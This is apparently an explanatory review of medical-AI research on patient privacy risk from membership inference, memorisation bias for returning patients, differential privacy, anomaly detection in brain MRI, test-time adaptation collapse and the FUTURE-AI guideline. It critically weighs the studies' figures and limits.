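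Knolle and colleagues attribute the trend to the models' capacity. But the last two rows use the same network, so the hundredfold increase in risk between them came with sharper images rather than greater capacity. The dataset has no patient identifiers, so they counted each of its 16,523 images as a separate patient. On CheXpert, a much larger chest X-ray collection, risk rose in the same way but stayed lower.

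The group explains the link between accuracy and exposure with other researchers' theory that a model has to memorise unusual examples to do well on rare cases. Memorising a patient's data can also skew later predictions about that patient, an effect the group calls memorisation bias.

Small groups were over-represented among the most exposed 1% of records. In the emergency department data, records of patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were in that 1% 126% more often than their share of the dataset would predict. The excess was 31% for Black patients and 18% for patients with cancer. Among the mammograms, those with findings suspicious of cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, although the models were trained only to assess breast density. These figures don't measure how exposed the top 1% was, and group size explained only part of the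 over-representation.

DP reduced the risk in the two datasets where the team tested it, ECGs and mammograms. But at ε = 1, some patients' scores exceeded the limit that record-level DP implies, because those patients had contributed several records. Knolle and colleagues conclude that full protection requires patient-level DP. This follows from the definition, though they didn't train such models to confirm it.

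### Which attack should hospitals worry about?

The group has given two different assessments of privacy risk. Like the preprint, the journal version by Ziller and colleagues treats membership inference as having little practical relevance. But Rueckert said of the 2026 study, which has the same senior authors, "This is not a tolerable risk" (TUM, *Study reveals privacy risks in medical AI*, 2026).

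The earlier judgement rested mainly on the attacker needing the target's record, which rules out many attackers. But Kaissis points out that the record could come from a cyberattack, and part of it may be enough. Some emergency patients remained highly exposed when the attacker knew only their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. So did some heart patients when the attacker had only one of the 12 signals in their ECG.

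Reference models are easy to obtain. Knolle and colleagues attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models using a third as the reference, with no training and no specialised hardware, and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The members came from one hospital and the non-members from another, so these scores may partly reflect differences between the hospitals.

The earlier judgement still seems reasonable for a general chest X-ray model, but not for one trained only on people with a particular disease. In TUM's hypothetical example, an insurer learns that an applicant's data helped train a tumour model and raises the premium, and the applicant never finds out why. Datasets limited to one disease also tend to be small, so a strict privacy budget often reduces accuracy most for the patients who most need it.

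The group's public statements leave out this loss of accuracy. Kaissis told TUM that the changes DP makes "do not affect the model's calculations", but the group's own results on skin lesions and liver tumours contradict this. The 2026 paper also expresses optimism that models can combine strong privacy guarantees with minimal loss of accuracy, and cites Ziller and colleagues among its evidence. Their results support this for 1.3 million images but not for 10,000.

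Knolle said in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted DP. Knolle and colleagues recommend that developers measure the risk to each patient and protect vulnerable models with DP, strict limits on who can use them, or both. Knolle fears that patients will otherwise become less willing to share their data, leaving even less data on rare diseases and minority groups to learn from.

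## Do the models stay reliable for returning patients and unfamiliar scans?

Memorisation can harm patients even when nobody attacks the model. Hospitals often use a model on the same population that supplied its training data. Germany's breast screening programme, for example, uses AI trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now screens, and the women who supplied those images will return for new ones. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether having a patient's old records in the training data changes the model's predictions on that patient's new ones, an effect the paper calls *memorisation bias*.

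In their example, a patient named Alice contributed three ECGs to the training data, all showing a normal heart rhythm. She later returns with a heart attack. A model trained with those ECGs gives a heart attack a much lower probability than a similar model trained without them, and a doctor who relies on the first model may miss the diagnosis.

### Measuring the effect of a patient's past

The team split each returning patient's records into older ones for training and newer ones for testing. As in their audit of membership inference, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, this time using only the older records. The audit compared the models on records that half of them had trained on, but here none had trained on the newer records used for testing.

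For each new record, the team measured how far apart the two groups of predictions were:

energy distance = 2 · (average gap between the groups) − (average gap within group 1) − (average gap within group 2)

Suppose two models trained on Alice's past data predict a 20% and a 30% chance of a heart attack, and two models trained without it predict 70% and 80%. The average gap between the groups is 50 points. The average gap within each group is 5 points, because it includes each model's gap of zero from itself. The energy distance is twice the gap between the groups minus the gap within each group, or 100 − 5 − 5 = 90. If both groups had predicted 20% and 30%, it would be 10 − 5 − 5 = 0. A statistical test then shows whether the distance is larger than chance would produce. As a check, the team divided the models into two groups at random, and the test flagged no records.

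With the real groups, it flagged records in all four datasets: two of ECGs, one of chest X-rays and one of emergency department records. Most shifts were small, but a few exceeded 70 percentage points. Shifts became rarer and smaller with time since the patient's last training record, but in an ECG dataset covering 1.8 million patients, some predictions still changed more than 25 years later. Few patients were followed for that long, so the study gives only a rough idea of how common such late shifts are.

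The type of model made a large difference. On the emergency records, the team compared three types that predict whether a patient will need a hospital bed or become critically ill:

| Model | New records affected | Training records affected | Largest shift on a new record | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.25% | 93.53% | 16.7 points | 0.834 |
| Neural network | 0.12% | 3.61% | 10.2 points | 0.834 |
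| Logistic regression | 0.04% | 0.77% | 1.2 points | 0.825 |

A random forest averages many decision trees, which use yes-or-no questions to sort patient records into small groups. In this study a group could be as small as four records, so a patient's own earlier records could make up much of it, which probably explains the high rates. Switching to the neural network would have cut the number of affected new records by a factor of almost 18 without lowering the AUC. That would be an easy remedy if it also works on other data.

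### Missed diagnoses and flattering tests

To see whether the shifts would change diagnoses, Knolle and colleagues set a cut-off for each condition and counted the models' correct and incorrect decisions. Models trained on a patient's past data were significantly worse at detecting conditions that were new to the patient. When the patient's health had not changed, these models were significantly better at detecting existing conditions and ruling out absent ones.

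The second result could mislead hospitals. Patients often return in the same state of health, so a trial on people who contributed training data could make a model look better than it is, because the average would hide how it performs on patients with new diseases. The team therefore recommends that trials report results for new conditions separately.

The harm is harder to judge. The abstract describes lower sensitivity for returning patients with new conditions, but the team measured this only in records where they had already detected memorisation, so the loss for an average returning patient must be smaller. The bias caused few missed diagnoses, even though the team had split the records in a way that made new conditions more common. The deployment was also simulated, with no doctor to overrule the model. All the data came from two Boston hospitals and included no mammograms, so the study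 gives reason to check screening programmes but doesn't show that they miss cancers this way.

### Protecting the patient instead of the record

The team then trained smaller models on the two ECG collections with DP, at privacy budgets of ε = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Record-level DP reduced memorisation bias but did not remove it. Even at ε = 1, a substantial share of new records still showed significant changes, and at the largest budgets some shifts exceeded 40 percentage points.

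Patient-level DP almost eliminated the bias. Two new records in the smaller collection were still affected at ε = 1,000, but none were at stricter budgets, and none in the larger collection were affected at any budget. This fits the group's earlier finding that record-level DP gives too little protection to patients with several records.

At ε = 1,000 the formal guarantee offers almost no protection, so it cannot explain this success. Clipping and noise may protect better in practice than the guarantee implies, as they did against reconstruction attacks. The team's implementation of patient-level DP may also have helped, because it kept only each patient's most recent training record and so gave the models less to memorise about any one person. But weak budgets do not solve the privacy problem, because at ε = 1,000 the models' predictions on 74,070 training records in the smaller collection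 still depended on whether the patient had been included, which is the signal that a membership inference attack uses.

Discarding records cut the smaller collection from 475,512 training records to 146,332 and the larger from 6.1 million to 1.8 million. The protected models were less accurate, partly because of the lost data. The team expects that better methods will allow several records per patient to be kept with a smaller penalty. Patient-level DP can also fail to protect someone who appears in the database under two identities.

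### Why hospitals cannot simply exclude these patients

It is hard to apply the obvious remedy, which is to use the model only on people whose data did not train it. Developers usually receive data without names, which is meant to protect patients but also makes it harder to warn them. Patients rarely learn that a particular model was trained on their records, because many jurisdictions allow such secondary use under a broad consent or a waiver. So when Alice returns, neither she nor the doctor nor the developer can easily tell that her old ECGs were in the training data.

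A hospital could ask the people who assembled the dataset for a list of contributors, but that list would reveal the same information as a successful membership inference attack. It could also run the attack itself to identify memorised patients, but this takes a lot of computation, and any patient it missed would remain unprotected. Reproducing the whole study means training 5,200 models, which takes about 10,000 hours on specialised processors. If a model's training data covered most of the population, excluding contributors would also leave few people to use it on. Patient-level DP avoids these problems because nobody needs to know who contributed, so it looks like the better option where there is enough data to keep the model accurate.

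### Finding diseases that were not in the training data

A model can also fail when a scan is unlike any it was trained on. Julia Schnabel's group has worked on this problem with Rueckert. A model trained on labelled examples of ten diseases may misread an eleventh, and for rare diseases there are few examples to label. Anomaly detection doesn't need labelled examples of disease because the model is trained only on healthy scans.

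The model learns to produce images of healthy brains. Given a scan with a tumour, it produces a version of the same brain without the tumour, and the software subtracts one from the other. If a tumour pixel has a brightness of 0.9 in the scan and 0.4 in the reconstruction, the difference of 0.5 marks it as abnormal. A healthy pixel might differ by only 0.02.

This fails if the model copies its input so faithfully that it reproduces the tumour, leaving no difference between input and output, or if it produces a blurry brain that differs from the input everywhere. Diffusion models, which add noise to a scan and then remove it, have the same problem. Too little noise leaves the tumour in place, while too much also changes the healthy anatomy. Newer methods first estimate which regions are suspicious and then replace only those.

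Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*, argue that researchers should test the reconstructions themselves as well as the number of abnormalities found. They propose three scores between 0 and 1. The Restoration Quality Index measures how closely the model reproduces healthy scans. The Anomaly to Healthy Index measures how closely a set of "repaired" scans resembles a set of healthy ones. The third, the Healthy Conservation and Anomaly Correction Index (CACI), rewards a model for changing diseased tissue while leaving the rest alone. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

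CACI = 2 / ( 1/S_h + 1/(S_h − S_a) )

where S_h is the similarity between scan and reconstruction in healthy regions and S_a is the similarity in abnormal ones. A good model with S_h = 0.9 and S_a = 0.3 scores 0.72. A model that blurs everything, with 0.4 and 0.3, scores 0.16, and one that copies its input scores 0.

The team compared 14 methods, trained on about 700 healthy brain scans. The tests used 171 abnormalities of many kinds and scans of 420 stroke patients. Four of the methods show the range of results. F1 is a score that also penalises false alarms, and all scores below are out of 100:

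| Method | Abnormalities found, of 171 | F1 | Dice, small strokes | Dice, large strokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder (compresses and rebuilds the scan) | 25 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 13.2 |
| pDDPM (diffusion, one patch at a time) | 153 | 27.6 | 3.7 | 43.7 |
| PHANES (replaces suspicious regions) | 157 | 39.1 | 5.5 | 54.4 |
| AutoDDPM (diffusion, replaces suspicious regions) | 159 | 41.5 | 8.6 | 37.8 |

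The software found 159 of 171 abnormalities, but an abnormality counted as found if the software flagged just 10% of the pixels in the box an expert had drawn around it, so the result is less close to clinical use than it sounds. The outlines were poor, especially for small strokes, even though the team had chosen the cut-off that gave the best result on the test scans. AutoDDPM's low score on large strokes may be partly unfair, since experts often include healthy tissue when they outline a large stroke.

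Methods with high scores on all three indices also tended to find more kinds of disease. This supports the indices, but Bercea, Rueckert and Schnabel developed AutoDDPM and several of its competitors themselves. An index that rewards leaving healthy tissue unchanged favours methods built to do so, so a comparison by another group would be more convincing.

Sixteen radiologists, 13 of them still in training, each rated 180 images for realism, quality and health without knowing which were real. The real scans scored only slightly higher than the artificial ones. The realism and quality ratings agreed closely with the Restoration Quality Index, and the health ratings agreed somewhat less well with the Anomaly to Healthy Index. The radiologists could not assess CACI, which requires seeing the scan and its reconstruction side by side. They also didn't use the software to look for disease, so the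 test doesn't show whether it would help them.

Bercea and colleagues used one slice from the middle of each brain, and they acknowledge that such models often fail to keep neighbouring slices consistent in 3D. They also left out 20 stroke scans with visible unlabelled artefacts, the kind of unfamiliar scans that a hospital's software would have to handle.

### Adapting to a new hospital

Sometimes the disease is familiar but the image is not, because another hospital uses a different scanner or a different dye for its tissue samples. *Test-time adaptation* adjusts a finished model to the new images without any labels. The most common approach, entropy minimisation, pushes the model towards more confident predictions. Entropy measures uncertainty:

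H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible label. A prediction of 60% normal and 40% tumour has an entropy of 0.67, while 95% and 5% gives 0.20. Adaptation changes the model to bring this number down, on the assumption that confident predictions are more often right.

The assumption can fail badly. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, which MCML lists as a spotlight presentation at the NeurIPS conference in December 2026, took a model trained on breast tissue images from one hospital and adapted it to others:

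| New hospital | Images with tumour | Model's "tumour" predictions before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Hospital 5 | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |

Adaptation helped at Hospital 4, but at Hospital 5 the model ended up classifying every image as normal. The change of hospital had already moved most tumour images to the "normal" side of the model's dividing line, and adaptation does not move that line. Making the model more confident about those images pushed them further to the wrong side and moved other images to that side too.

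The proposed remedy gives each predicted label the same total influence, so a common label no longer outweighs a rare one. Each image gets the weight 1/(K · P), where K is the number of possible labels and P is the share of all predictions that have the same label as that image. At Hospital 5, 85% of predictions are "normal" and 15% are "tumour", so each "normal" prediction gets 1/(2 × 0.85) = 0.59 and each "tumour" prediction gets 1/(2 × 0.15) = 3.33.

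On the breast tissue data, this raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each label) from 87.4% to 96.5% with one type of network. Ordinary entropy minimisation reached 87.9%. The model did not collapse for any pair of hospitals. The gains elsewhere were smaller: from 86.6% to 89.9% on tumours in other organs, from 59.4% to 62.7% on mammograms, and from 42.9% to 44.0% on three types of brain tumour. The mammogram and brain tumour results are still far too low for clinical use. With a second type of network, the brain tumour result fell slightly.

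About half of the breast tissue images contain tumour, which suits a method that gives both labels equal influence. In a screening programme nearly everyone is healthy, so a model should predict "normal" far more often than "tumour", and giving extra weight to the few "tumour" predictions could cause false alarms. Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may be less accurate when the mix of labels shifts. The standard version of their method did worse than ordinary entropy minimisation for one of the two networks when everyday photographs arrived sorted by label.

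### The FUTURE-AI guideline

A model that keeps adjusting itself also creates a legal problem. Current regulations prevent changes after release because such changes would invalidate the manufacturer's original tests, as Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues (2025) point out in *FUTURE-AI*, a guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare published in the BMJ. They want future rules to allow local adjustments within limits set beforehand. Schnabel and Kaissis co-wrote the guideline, and its preprint (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023) also lists Rueckert as an author.

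The name stands for six principles:

- **Fairness:** the tool performs equally well for different groups of patients.
- **Universality:** it works outside the place where its developers built it.
- **Traceability:** developers and hospitals document and monitor it throughout its life.
- **Usability:** it is safe and useful in everyday clinical work.
- **Robustness:** it stays accurate when the input data vary.
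- **Explainability:** it gives doctors meaningful information about the reasons for its results.

Six working groups of three experts drafted 55 recommendations. A panel of 72 experts voted on them and cut the list to 22, leaving 16 disputed points. Further rounds expanded the list to 30, and 44 newcomers, including patient advocates and more experts from Africa, Asia and Latin America, were invited to comment. After four online meetings in June 2023 and a final vote, fewer than 5% of the 117 experts, who came from 50 countries, disagreed with any given recommendation.

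The experts reached this agreement partly by removing what they disagreed about. They discarded recommendations that prescribed particular methods and dropped a requirement that third parties carry out clinical evaluations, because it was impractical at scale. These cuts make the guideline widely applicable but less demanding.

The guideline covers privacy in its general recommendations, which were added after the panel's first survey, and not in its six principles. It recommends that developers protect data throughout a tool's life, for example with DP, encryption or federated learning, and weigh the benefits to patients against the risk of re-identification. It sets no privacy budget and does not specify whether DP should protect records or patients. A developer could therefore follow the guideline by using record-level DP and still leave the memorisation bias that Knolle and colleagues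 found.

To make tools robust, Lekadir and colleagues ask developers to list the variations expected in use, such as different scanners or patients who move during a scan, then train each tool on data that represent them and test it under those conditions. They also recommend testing each tool on local patients before use. This is good advice for unfamiliar scanners, but if the tool was trained on data from those same patients, memorisation bias could inflate the result. Hospitals would need to test the tool separately on new patients, or at least on patients with new conditions.

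A vote can show what experts from many fields consider important, but showing that tools built this way make fewer mistakes or harm fewer patients would require comparing them with other tools in use. The authors acknowledge that some recommendations have no agreed standard, that nobody has settled who is liable for errors, and that the costs could put small developers and poorer health systems at a disadvantage. Schnabel was more confident in Helmholtz Munich's interview *FUTURE-AI*, saying that the guidelines "will by design result in trustworthy, transparent and deployable medical AI tools". Asked where in healthcare the principles were already contributing to reliable AI, Schnabel explained what fairness requires but did not name a hospital or a tool.
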